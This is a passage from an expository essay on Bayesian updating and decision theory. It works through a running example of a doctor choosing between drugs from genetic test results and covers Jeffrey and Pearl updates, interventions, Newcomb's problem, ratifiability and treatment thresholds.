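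Jill can't tell which of these situations she is in from the reports she receives. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any distribution of observations is consistent with coarsening at random, so she has to ask about the courier, the software and the patients who stay at home. She also can't always safely assume coarsening at random by default. Grünwald and Halpern show that for some sets of possible observations, the condition can hold only if the agent gives probability zero to states she had considered possible.

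### A smudged report

So far Jill has always known what her data were. Suppose instead that someone has spilled coffee on the report, and she can't be sure whether it reads 1 or 2. Let the prior for variant 1 be 0.2 for now, to show how two ways of handling this differ. Jill then expects a report to read 1 with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. A legible 1 would raise her probability for variant 1 to $0.18/0.26 \approx 0.69$, and a legible 2 would lower it to $0.02/0.74 \approx 0.03$.

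The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule averages these two posteriors. If $q$ is Jill's credence, after looking at the smudge, that the report reads 1, then

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{variant 1}) = q\,P(\text{variant 1} \mid \text{reads 1}) + (1-q)\,P(\text{variant 1} \mid \text{reads 2}).$$

With $q = 0.75$, this is $0.75 \times 0.69 + 0.25 \times 0.03 \approx 0.53$.

Pearl's method of "virtual evidence" treats the smudge's appearance as ordinary data by adding a variable for it to the graph, with an arrow from the report. Jill then needs only a likelihood ratio. Suppose a report that reads 1 is three times as likely as a report that reads 2 to produce a smudge that looks like this one. The likelihood of the smudge is then proportional to $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$ under variant 1 and to $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$ under variant 2. Jill multiplies her prior odds of 1 to 4 by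 $2.8/1.2$ and gets odds of 7 to 12, which give variant 1 a probability of about 0.37.

Someone who says "75% sure it's a 1" might mean either 0.75 or 3 to 1, but these are different inputs. The 0.75 is Jill's final credence about the report, which already accounts for only 26% of reports reading 1. The 3 to 1 describes only the smudge, and a stranger who knew nothing about gene variants could supply it. Combined with the 26%, it gives Jill a credence of about 0.51 that the report reads 1. She would need a ratio of about 8.5 to 1 to reach 0.75, and putting that ratio into Pearl's calculation gives 0.53, the same as Jeffrey's rule. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, gives the general translation in both directions and credits it to Chan and Darwiche. With the original prior of 0.5, a report is equally likely to read 1 or 2, so the two inputs are equivalent and both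 methods give 0.70.

Confusing Jeffrey's rule with Pearl's method can produce a large error. Jacobs works through a textbook problem in which someone is 70% sure that he heard his burglar alarm, and the prior probability of a burglary is 1%. Jeffrey's rule gives a burglary probability of about 69%, while Pearl's method gives about 2%. Someone who says he is "70% sure" has probably not considered how rarely the alarm goes off, and in that case 2% is much nearer the truth.

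Jeffrey's rule and likelihood ratios also treat repeated evidence differently. Jeffrey's rule uses only the latest $q$, which makes sense because $q$ is supposed to sum up all Jill's evidence so far. If one look at the report leaves her at $q = 0.75$ and a later look leaves her at 0.6, the rule uses 0.6. Likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence multiply, so their order doesn't matter, but Jill must not count the same smudge twice.

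There is no settled account of when to use Pearl's rule and when to use Jeffrey's. Jacobs suggests Jeffrey's for "correction" to a surprising new state of affairs and Pearl's for "improvement" of existing beliefs, but admits that this is vague. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) associates Pearl's rule with the probability that an individual has a disease, based on a few tests, and Jeffrey's with a population and many tests. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) traces the difference to whether one assumes independence. For a single report, it seems enough to ask what the number already includes. A technician or an instrument with a known error rate supplies a likelihood ratio, which calls for Pearl's rule. Jeffrey's rule is for an agent who knows her final credence but can't say how probable the experience was. Under either rule, the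 smudge must provide evidence about the variant only through what the report reads.

Jeffrey's rule is also useful when the data have no place in the model. In an example that Jacobs takes from Dietrich, List and Bradley, Ann is deciding whether to hire Bob. She thinks the probability that he is competent is 1/2, and it would rise to 4/5 if she learned that he had relevant experience. She opens his letter to find out, but first notices that his written English is poor, which she had never thought to include in her model. Her credence in his competence drops to 1/8, and Jeffrey's rule updates her other beliefs to match. When she then reads that he does have experience, she conditions on it in the ordinary way, and her credence in his competence rises to 4/11.

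### Arguments for conditioning

Bayes' rule is a theorem about an agent's probabilities at a single time. Conditioning is the further requirement that when she learns $E$, her new probability for $H$ should be her old $P(H \mid E)$. This doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, but there are three main arguments for it.

One argument for conditioning, known as a "Dutch book" argument, is that an agent who plans to update differently can be led to accept bets that together lose her money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, one of the two main features of the Bayesian approach is testing rationality by whether an agent's beliefs lead her to defeat herself, as these arguments do. Suppose Jill's prior is again 0.5, and she plans to move only to 0.8 if the test gives result 1. A bookmaker who knows this sells her a bet for \$90 that pays \$100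 if John has variant 1, with a refund if the result is 2. She considers the price fair because her current probability for variant 1 given result 1 is 0.9. If the result is 1, he buys the bet back for \$80, which she then considers fair, so she loses \$10. He also offers her an even bet in which she wins \$5 on result 1 and loses \$5 on result 2, which leaves her \$5 down whatever the result. If she planned to move to more than 0.9, he would reverse the trades. No such set of bets works against an agent who plans to condition.

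One might reply that Jill could just refuse to bet, or that losing money is a practical problem and not a defect in her beliefs. The expected-utility argument doesn't need a bookmaker. Before the test, Jill can choose a plan that assigns an action to each result. For a given result $E$, an action $a$ contributes

$$\sum_v P(v \text{ and } E)\,u(a,v) = P(E)\sum_v P(v \mid E)\,u(a,v)$$

to the plan's expected utility, where $v$ ranges over the variants. Since $P(E)$ is the same for every action, the best plan always picks the action that looks best under $P(v \mid E)$. If Jill conditions, she will want to carry out this plan when the result arrives. If she updates in some other way, she may prefer an action that her current beliefs tell her to avoid.

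The accuracy argument leaves actions out altogether. Measure the inaccuracy of a credence by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if John has variant 1 and 0 if he doesn't. If Jill plans to adopt credence $x$ on result 1, her expected inaccuracy given that result is

$$0.9(1-x)^2 + 0.1x^2.$$

This is lowest at $x = 0.9$, where it equals 0.09. At $x = 0.8$ it is 0.10. But the conclusion depends on the measure. With plain distance instead of squared distance, the best choice would be $x = 1$, so a 90% test would make Jill certain. Defenders of the argument restrict it to measures on which every probability function has the best expected score when the expectation is calculated with that same function. This restriction is reasonable, but it assumes much of the conclusion.

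All three arguments apply to a plan made before the data arrive, so they need the further premise that Jill should stick to it afterward. They also assume that she knows in advance what she might observe and will learn exactly which of those things happened. They don't support naive conditioning in the Monty Hall problem.

### Observations with probability zero

Suppose Jill is certain that the tests share every error when the lab runs both on one sample, but the results come back as 1 and 2. She had given this outcome probability zero under either variant, so Bayes' rule has her divide zero by zero. The three arguments can't resolve this, because her plan for an event of probability zero adds nothing to any expected value.

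She could have protected herself by allowing even a 1% chance that the lab used separate samples. The disagreement would then have convinced her that it did, and left her with a probability of 0.5 for the variant. But an agent can only allow for possibilities she has thought of.

The standard definition of conditional probability requires data with positive probability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes’ Theorem* mentions, one can instead take conditional probabilities as basic, and they then make sense even for events of probability zero. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use this idea to study how an agent revises her causal model. Their agent is unsure which of a finite number of causal models is true, and may give some of them probability zero. She has a "conditional probability system", which supplies a distribution $\mu_F$ for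 every nonempty set $F$ of models. This is what she would believe if she learned that the true model was in $F$. Each $\mu_F$ gives $F$ probability 1, and the distributions fit together by the usual product rule: if $F''$ is part of $F'$ and $F'$ is part of $F$, then

$$\mu_F(F'') = \mu_{F'}(F'') \times \mu_F(F').$$

After an observation, the agent discards every model that could not have produced it. She takes the distribution for the remaining set and reweights each model by how probable the observation is under that model. If she had given that set positive probability, this gives the same result as Bayes' rule. If she hadn't, she uses beliefs that had not affected her choices until then. Halpern and colleagues interpret these beliefs as an analyst's description of how she would react, so she need not have them in mind beforehand.

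In the main example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, certain that this will reduce the number of cobras. People start breeding cobras for the money, many of the snakes escape, and the cobra population grows. No model the governor believed in can explain this, so he falls back on one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

His recovery is less impressive than it looks, because Halpern and colleagues stipulate that his fallback is the true model. Jill's case shows how much the choice of fallback matters. Suppose her fallback gives probability 0.5 to separate samples and 0.5 to a single sample with a clerk who typed in the second result at random. With separate samples, a 1 followed by a 2 has probability 0.09 under either variant. With the careless clerk, it has probability 0.45 under variant 1 and 0.05 under variant 2. Averaging over the two models gives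 0.27 under variant 1 and 0.07 under variant 2, so Jill should give variant 1 a probability of about 0.79. If her fallback had included only separate samples, she would give it 0.5. The product rule holds either way, and nothing else in the theory favors one fallback over the other.

Unlike the governor, some agents never find out that they are wrong. Halpern and colleagues also describe a tribe whose members pray every morning because they believe the sun won't rise otherwise. They never skip a day and the sun always rises, so their false model predicts everything they see. In another example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, left and right. She is sure that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but she doesn't know which is which. In fact both succeed 50% of the time. While she keeps choosing right, her results fit the model in which left is better, so she eventually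 switches to left. Her results then fit the model in which right is better, so she eventually switches back. Every result is possible under both of her models, so she never has to turn to a different one, and she keeps switching forever.

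## Predicting what an action will do: intervening versus observing

Jill's next task is to work out how likely each outcome is under each drug. Suppose she has no test result yet and tries a shortcut, which is to look up how earlier patients fared. Their doctors knew each patient's variant and always gave the matching drug, so B cured every recorded patient who took it. Going by the records, B is certain to cure John and is worth 100, which beats A's 90. But Jill doesn't know John's variant. If she gives him B, there is an even chance that he has variant 2 and dies, so B is really worth

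$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-100) = 0.$$

The records are accurate, and a million more would show the same pattern. But they describe patients whose doctors had a reason to choose B, and Jill has no such reason.

### The do-operator

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, distinguish conditioning on a variable from intervening on it. Conditioning on drug B only narrows attention to the patients who took it, while intervening changes the system by fixing the drug at B. The probability of outcome $x$ is $P(x \mid a)$ among cases where $a$ happens to occur, and $P(x \mid do(a))$ if someone sets $a$. In their example, ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so a day with low sales will probably have less crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not reduce crime.

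In the graph, an intervention removes every arrow into the variable that the agent sets. The graph for the hospital's records has an arrow from variant to drug, because the earlier doctors prescribed by variant. Jill's decision removes that arrow. The arrows from drug and variant to outcome stay, because B acts on John's body the same way no matter who prescribes it or why.

The same cut works on the probabilities. Let $s$ be the hidden state, here the variant. The probability of any combination of variant, drug and outcome in the records is

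$$P(s, a, x) = P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(x \mid a, s).$$

The middle factor describes the earlier doctors' prescribing habits. Setting the drug deletes this factor and leaves the other two alone. Adding up over the hidden states then gives the adjustment formula:

$$P(x \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(x \mid a, s).$$

Ordinary conditioning gives something very similar:

$$P(x \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,P(x \mid a, s).$$

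The two calculations differ only in their weights. Everyone who took B in the records had variant 1, so $P(\text{variant 1} \mid B) = 1$, whereas the adjustment formula uses the registry's 0.5.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply the formula to a study in which 700 patients chose for themselves whether to take a drug. Of those who took it, 78% recovered, against 83% of those who didn't, so the drug looks harmful. But recovery was more common with the drug than without it among both men (93% against 87%) and women (73% against 69%). The overall rate was lower with the drug because three quarters of the people who took it were women, who recovered less often than men whether or not they took it. Weighting the results for each sex by its share of all patients (51% men, 49% women) gives a recovery rate of about 83% if everyone takes the drug and 78% if nobody does.

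This calculation needs some patients of each sex in each group. Jill couldn't do it from her hospital's records, since no patient with variant 2 ever took B. She can fill in that term only because she already knows the mechanism. If the pharmacy had mixed up the two drugs in one case in ten, the records alone would be enough, provided they listed the variant. They would show that B cured 90% of the people who took it, which would make it look worth 80. But split by variant, they would show that it cured everyone with variant 1 and killed everyone with variant 2, and the formula would give 0 again.

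Records often leave out the hidden state, but an analyst can still adjust for other variables if they meet the "backdoor criterion". This criterion requires that none of them is an effect of the action and that together they block every path between action and outcome that has an arrow into the action. For example, if the earlier doctors had prescribed based on the test result without knowing the variant, adjusting for the test result would be enough.

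### What the action leaves unchanged

The probability that John has the variant doesn't change when Jill prescribes the drug, because no chain of arrows leads from the drug to the variant. The same is true of the test result, his age and anything else that isn't downstream of her choice, so she only has to recalculate the probabilities of what is downstream.

Confusing intervening with observing can hide a drug's benefits. In another of Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's examples, a drug affects recovery partly through its effect on blood pressure, which the researchers measure at the end of the study. Adjusting for blood pressure would mean comparing treated and untreated patients whose pressure ended up the same, so the comparison would leave out any effect the drug had by changing it. Nothing in the model influences who takes the drug, so there is no arrow to cut and $P(x \mid do(a)) = P(x \mid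 a)$.

The method also assumes that the act of setting a variable has no side effects. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention that a patient forced to take a drug despite his religious objections may respond differently from one who takes it willingly. If compulsion affects the outcome, the graph needs a separate variable for it.

### Update first, then intervene

When Jill does have data $e$, such as a test result, she should first update her probabilities for the variant by Bayes' rule and then set the drug:

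$$P(x \mid do(a), e) = \sum_s P(s \mid e)\,P(x \mid a, s).$$

After result 1, the probability that B would cure John is 0.9. The formula has no further term for the test result because the result affects John's health only through what she prescribes.

The standard notation suggests the opposite order. *Formalizing Statistical Causality via Modal Logic* (2022) notes that in an expression like $P(x \mid do(a), e)$, the conditioning comes after the intervention. The order makes no difference for a test result. Prescribing B changes neither $P(s)$ nor $P(e \mid s)$, so Jill gets the same posterior for the variant either way.

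The order does matter when the action could affect the data. Suppose John had the same complaint last year, took B and recovered completely. He must have variant 1, so C would kill him. But suppose Jill's model has only one variable for the drug and one for the outcome. If she sets the drug to C and then conditions on "full cure", she will conclude that John has variant 2, since C cures nobody else. She can avoid this mistake by updating first, or by giving last year's drug and outcome their own variables, which today's prescription can't affect.

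Other people's choices can also be data. If John's file shows that a doctor who knew his variant once chose B for him, Jill can be sure that John has variant 1. Her own choice of B is not evidence about his variant, because she makes it without knowing which one he has.

### When the agent's choice is evidence

In some problems, the agent's choice seems to be evidence about a hidden state that it can't affect. The best-known medical example is the smoking lesion, which *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) calls "Fisher's smoking gene problem". In the example, smoking is harmless, although it actually causes lung cancer, and a gene (a lesion in other versions) causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Suppose the gene always causes cancer and nothing else does, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the gene, and smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer −100. Should someone who would enjoy smoking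 abstain?

Richard Jeffrey's theory, now called evidential decision theory, weights each state by its probability given the act:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a, s).$$

If the agent's probabilities match the frequencies, smoking is worth $1 - 80 = -79$ and abstaining is worth $-20$, so she should abstain. Causal decision theorists object that abstaining would only be evidence that she has better genes and would not improve them. They use the same probability of the gene, $g$, for both acts. Smoking is then worth $1 - 100g$ and abstaining $-100g$, so smoking is better by 1 whatever $g$ is.

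There are several formulas for the causal theory. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, ask what would happen if the agent performed each act. Writing $a > x$ for "if I were to do $a$, $x$ would happen", their formula is

$$U(a) = \sum_x P(a > x)\,u(x).$$

David Lewis instead averages over "dependency hypotheses", each of which fully specifies how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now:

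$$U(a) = \sum_K P(K)\,u(a, K).$$

Brian Skyrms takes each $K$ to be a full specification of the relevant factors that the agent can't influence, and spells out the chances within it:

$$U(a) = \sum_K P(K) \sum_x P(x \mid a, K)\,u(a, K, x).$$

The probabilities in Skyrms's formula are those of the adjustment formula, with $K$ as the hidden state. For Jill, $K$ has two possible values, one for each variant, and B comes out at 0.

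Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that these formulas agree under fairly mild assumptions. They can give different values if there is no fact about how a chance event would have turned out. Suppose a bet on a coin flip is sure to lose the agent either \$99 or \$100. If neither "I would lose \$99" nor "I would lose \$100" is true, the agent gives both a probability of zero, and Gibbard and Harper's formula values the bet at zero, the same as refusing it. Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas use only the coin's chances. Similarly, for the version of drug B that kills 3% of matching patients, their formulas use only the 3%, while Gibbard and Harper's requires a fact about whether John would survive.

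Evidential decision theorists don't have to repeat Jill's mistake with the records. The probabilities in Jeffrey's formula are her own, and she knows that she is choosing without the information the earlier doctors had. Her probability that John has variant 1, given that she prescribes B, is still 0.5, so the evidential and causal formulas both give B a value of 0. The same point weakens some standard examples against conditioning. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, warns that conditioning would lead patients to avoid the doctor in order to make serious illness less likely. But a patient who already knows his symptoms may learn little more about his health from deciding to make an appointment.

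### Newcomb's problem

The most famous case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, or left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both.

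| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. By Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is worth $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$, and taking both is worth $0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$. Taking one box has the higher value at any accuracy above 50.05%. By the causal formulas, the agent's choice doesn't change the probability that the million is in the box, so taking both is always worth \$1,000 more.

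The main argument for taking both boxes is dominance, since doing so pays \$1,000 more in each column. But dominance reasoning isn't always safe. A student might argue that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she shouldn't study. This ignores that studying makes her more likely to pass. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* states the traditional requirement that the states in the table must be independent of the acts. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about whether this means causal or probabilistic independence, because the prediction is causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice.

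The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. With these numbers they average \$990,000, while people who take both average \$11,000. The usual causal reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the problem rewards irrationality. Each person who took one box and found a million could have had another \$1,000 by taking both. The causal theorist can also agree that someone who expects to face the problem should become disposed to take one box, since this would affect the prediction. That seems to account for most of what is persuasive in the argument from wealth, which compares kinds of people rather than the acts available to an agent whose boxes are already full or empty. Still, the causal theorist must then call an act irrational while recommending that people train themselves to do it.

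### Knowing one's own motives

Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory, applied properly, also favors smoking and taking both boxes. The drug example contains a simple version of his idea. If Jill always gives B after test result 1 and C after result 2, a colleague who sees her prescribe B should raise his probability for variant 1 to 0.9. Jill learns nothing from her own prescription, because she has already seen the result that prompted it.

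Now suppose the smoking gene influences what people do only by giving them a craving. An agent who notices her craving has evidence that she has the gene, and whether she then smokes adds nothing:

$$P(\text{gene} \mid \text{craving, smokes}) = P(\text{gene} \mid \text{craving, abstains}).$$

Jeffrey's formula now favors smoking, by the same margin of 1 as the causal formulas. Philosophers call this the "tickle defense", after the inner feeling that reveals the gene. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's beliefs and desires correspond to the craving. If they lead to both her choice and the prediction, and she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box.

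The tickle defense requires agents to know a lot about themselves. Lewis objected that a theory of rational choice should also cover agents who don't know their own motives. Paul Horwich pointed out that an agent might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice, in which case the choice would still be informative. Eells answered with a version in which the agent keeps updating on her own deliberation. But Simon Huttegger, who develops this approach, concedes that the two theories can still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does, as Newcomb's predictor may well. The defense works much better for smoking, where a craving is easy to notice, than for Newcomb's problem, where the theories disagree most sharply.

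### Is the choice an intervention?

As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour think everyone should use Jeffrey's formula, and that the two camps disagree only about the causal model, specifically whether the agent's act counts as an intervention. If it does, her choice breaks the link between the act and its usual causes, so seeing herself smoke is no evidence of the gene. Otherwise, the link and the evidence remain. Causal models, which Pearl thinks settle the debate, give a way to calculate the effect of an intervention, but someone still has to decide whether a given choice is one and which variable it sets.

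Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, uses this freedom to argue that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended taking both since 1976, but came to find the reply that the game rewards irrationality "self-pitying". Both his graph and an earlier one by Eells separate the decision from the act that carries it out. In Eells's graph, an unknown common cause has arrows to the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. Setting the decision cuts the arrow into it and does not change the prediction, so the agent should take both boxes. Spohn removes the unknown cause and draws arrows from the decision to both the act and the prediction. Setting the decision then changes the prediction without backward causation, so deciding to take one box brings about the million.

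Spohn illustrates the difference with a variant of the smoking case. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, abstaining is pointless. But if the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking, a rational person would try not to have the desire and so wouldn't smoke. He finds the argument even clearer in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, where a scientist offers \$10,000 to anyone who by midnight intends to drink a toxin the next day that will make them ill for a few hours. A brain scan checks the intention, and those who have it get paid whether or not they drink. Spohn argues that a rational agent makes a firm decision before midnight, collects the money and then drinks without reconsidering.

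The toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem may first learn of the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, without thinking about it, and that the predictor detected her steady rationality. He acknowledges that this may be the weak part of his account. I think the weakness is serious, because if the agent can still make up her mind in front of the boxes, that decision comes too late to cause the prediction, and Spohn's graph doesn't describe her situation. His argument still shows that causal decision theory has no fixed verdict on Newcomb's problem until someone specifies when the agent decides and what the predictor responds to.

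### Death in Damascus

Even when everyone agrees on the causal model, it may not give a stable recommendation. In a case that Gibbard and Harper borrowed from literature, a man in Damascus knows that Death is due to meet him at midnight. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he survives if Death goes to the other city. Death chooses a city by predicting where the man will be. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time, surviving has utility 100, and dying has utility −100.

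If $p$ is the man's probability that Death will be in Damascus, staying is worth $100 - 200p$ and leaving is worth $200p - 100$. His journey doesn't affect Death's plans, but his decision is evidence about them. Once he decides to stay, $p$ becomes 0.9, so staying is worth −80 and leaving is worth 80. If he then decides to leave, $p$ becomes 0.1 and the values swap, so whichever city he chooses, the other then has the higher expected utility.

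Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if the act still has the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent would have on finally deciding to perform it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. For the man trying to avoid Death, neither city is ratifiable. William Harper and Paul Weirich adapted the idea to causal decision theory, where the man has a ratifiable option only if he has a coin whose fall Death can't predict. If he decides to go wherever the coin sends him, Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying, leaving and flipping are then all worth 0, so he has no reason to change his plan.

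Skyrms and Eells model the deliberation itself. Let $q$ be the man's current probability that he will stay, so that $p = 0.1 + 0.8q$. When $q$ is above 0.5, leaving looks better and he lowers $q$. When it is below 0.5, he raises it. He settles at 0.5, where the two cities look equally good. If the journey to Aleppo lowers his utility by 10 units, he settles at about 0.53 instead. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both accept that rational deliberation can end in a set of probabilities like this. If the man then regrets the city he ends up in, Arntzenius counts the regret against the rationality of going there, but Joyce doesn't. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to end in a choice of one option, since the man has to be in one city or the other.

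Other proposals do favour one city. Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist’s guide to managing the news*, argues that an agent should heed the news that an act would make things worse, but ignore news about how good things already are. He and David Barnett have each proposed degrees of ratifiability. With two options, an act's score is its value minus the value of the alternative, both calculated on the supposition that the agent performs the act. If the journey lowers the man's utility by 10, staying scores $-80 - 70 = -150$ and leaving scores $-90 - 80 = -170$, so he should stay. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores 1,000 and taking one scores −1,000, so the agent should take both, as causal decision theory usually recommends. Jack Spencer objects that in some cases this method forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that has better prospects than any other.

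Evidential decision theorists don't face this instability. Jeffrey's formula evaluates each act using probabilities conditional on that act, so staying is worth −80 and leaving −90, and these values don't change as the man deliberates. Functional decision theory also avoids the problem. Its defenders ask what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a particular answer, and they treat the prediction as depending on that answer. They too would have the man stay, but they also favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which most causal theorists won't accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats how to choose when every option is unratifiable as an open problem, and cites an argument by Gallow that any theory free of instability must give up the sure-thing principle, a form of dominance.

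## Computing expected utility and choosing

Jill now has a posterior for John's variant, and she can predict what each drug would do to a patient with either one. Combining these with the utilities gives the expected utility of an action $a$ given data $e$:

$$EU(a \mid e) = \sum_s P(s \mid e) \sum_x P(x \mid do(a), s)\,U(x).$$

For each hidden state $s$, the inner sum averages the utilities of the outcomes $x$ that the action might produce. The outer sum averages those results over the hidden states, weighting each by its posterior probability. The formula uses $do(a)$ because Jill is setting the drug herself rather than observing who took it.

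With the original drugs, the inner sum has only one term because the drug and variant together determine the outcome. If $p$ is Jill's probability that John has variant 1, the expected utility is 90 for drug A, $100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100$ for drug B, and $100 - 200p$ for drug C.

| Data | $p$ | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.5 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| One result of 1 | 0.9 | 90 | 80 | −80 |
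| Two results of 1 | 0.988 | 90 | 97.6 | −97.6 |
| One result of 1 and one of 2 | 0.5 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Without a test, Jill should prescribe A. After one result of 1, she should still prescribe A, even though she is now 90% sure that B would cure John completely. After a second result of 1, she should prescribe B.

B is better than A when $200p - 100 > 90$, which means $p > 0.95$. This is the same 95% Jill used to set the utility of a partial cure, so the calculation only applies a judgment she had already made. By symmetry, C is best when $p$ is below 0.05, and A is best in between.

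Jill should switch from A to B at odds of 19 to 1. One result of 1 gives odds of 9 to 1, and two give 81 to 1. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab ran every test on one sample, two agreeing results still give about 43 to 1, so she should choose B. With the same doubt, twenty agreeing results give just under 20 to 1, and a twenty-first lowers the odds to 18.8 to 1, so she should go back to A. If death has a utility of −99,900, the figure for a less reckless doctor, she needs odds of 9,999 to 1 before prescribing B, which takes five agreeing tests with independent errors.

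### Choosing a drug that is never the best

After one test, A has an expected utility 10 higher than B, even though some other drug would be better for John than A whichever variant he has. B has a 0.9 probability of being the best drug, in which case it is better than A by 10, and a 0.1 probability of being worse than A by 190. An agent that chose the action most likely to be best would choose B, because that rule ignores how much better or worse each action would be.

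The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a much weaker principle needs qualifying, namely that if an agent is certain she ought to do something given all the facts, then she ought to do it given her evidence. Jill is certain that she ought not to prescribe A given all the facts, but given her evidence she ought to prescribe it. "Not prescribing A" covers both the cure and the poison, and Jill can't choose it without choosing something more specific.

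A doctor who treats the most probable variant as certain will prescribe B after one result of 1, which loses 10 in expected utility. Among a thousand such patients, B would kill about 100 and give the other 900 a full cure instead of a partial one. The expected loss from this shortcut is $190 - 200p$, which falls from 90 at $p = 0.5$ to zero at $p = 0.95$. Above 0.95, the shortcut and the full calculation lead to the same choice. A doctor can therefore safely ignore a small remaining doubt only after checking that it is small compared with what is at stake.

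### Thresholds for treatments and warnings

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a general version of this switching point. A patient has some disease with probability $p$, and a doctor must decide whether to treat. Let $B$ be how much better off a patient with the disease is if treated, and $H$ how much worse off a patient without it is if treated. Treatment has the higher expected utility when $pB > (1-p)H$. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as

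$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}.$$

For Jill, "disease" is variant 1, treating means giving drug B, and not treating means giving drug A. The benefit is $100 - 90 = 10$ and the harm is $90 - (-100) = 190$, so the threshold is $1/(1 + 10/190) = 0.95$.

A choice between two actions and two states involves four utilities, but only the ratio of benefit to harm affects which action is better. As *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* notes, an analyst can therefore specify only the probability threshold for acting, without assigning the utilities. This is often easier because most doctors could say how sure they would need to be before risking a death, while few could assign a utility to it.

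According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors haven't used the threshold model widely, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. One explanation they offer is that analysts have applied the model to cases it doesn't fit. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot might have another. If the doctor uses the chance of another clot as the probability of disease, and also scores the outcomes by the chance of a clot, she counts the same risk twice.

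Their solution is to treat the predisposition to clots as certain and put the threshold on the risk of a clot. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of clots and causes a bleed as serious as a clot in 2% of patients. The drug does more good than harm if 80% of the patient's clot risk is more than 2%, so the threshold is a risk of $0.02/0.8 = 2.5\%$. A patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot should have a threshold of 5%. This decision has a known state and a chancy mechanism, whereas the original model was for an uncertain state.

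Meteorologists have a similar rule for weather warnings. If precautions cost $C$ and prevent a loss of $L$, going without them has an expected cost of $pL$, where $p$ is the probability of bad weather. Precautions are therefore worth taking when $p$ exceeds $C/L$. This is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold with a harm of $C$ and a benefit of $L - C$.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth \$10, when they run to help, and a wolf would take about three sheep worth \$200 each. The ratio of cost to loss is $60/600 = 0.1$, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his warnings might then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three.

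If false alarms make people ignore warnings, the forecaster should wait until she is more confident. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of people who heed warnings equals the threshold $t$ at which the forecaster issues them. Warnings then cover a fraction $1 - t^2$ of all expected losses, and a fraction $t$ of people act on them. If precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold maximizes $t(1 - t^2)$ and is about 0.58. Roulston and Smith suggest that this could justify the UK Met Office's 60% threshold for early warnings of severe weather, which looks much too high by the ordinary rule.

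The ordinary rule is still right for a villager deciding whether to run. The boy is deciding whether to shout, so his causal model must include an arrow from past false alarms to the villagers' response.

The threshold varies from user to user, so a forecast that states only the most probable weather will suit some people and fail others. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared two European forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day, one a single high-resolution forecast and the other a probability from an ensemble of forecasts. The ensemble was worth more at every ratio of cost to loss. Users with a very high or very low ratio would have done better to ignore the single forecast and rely on how often it rains.

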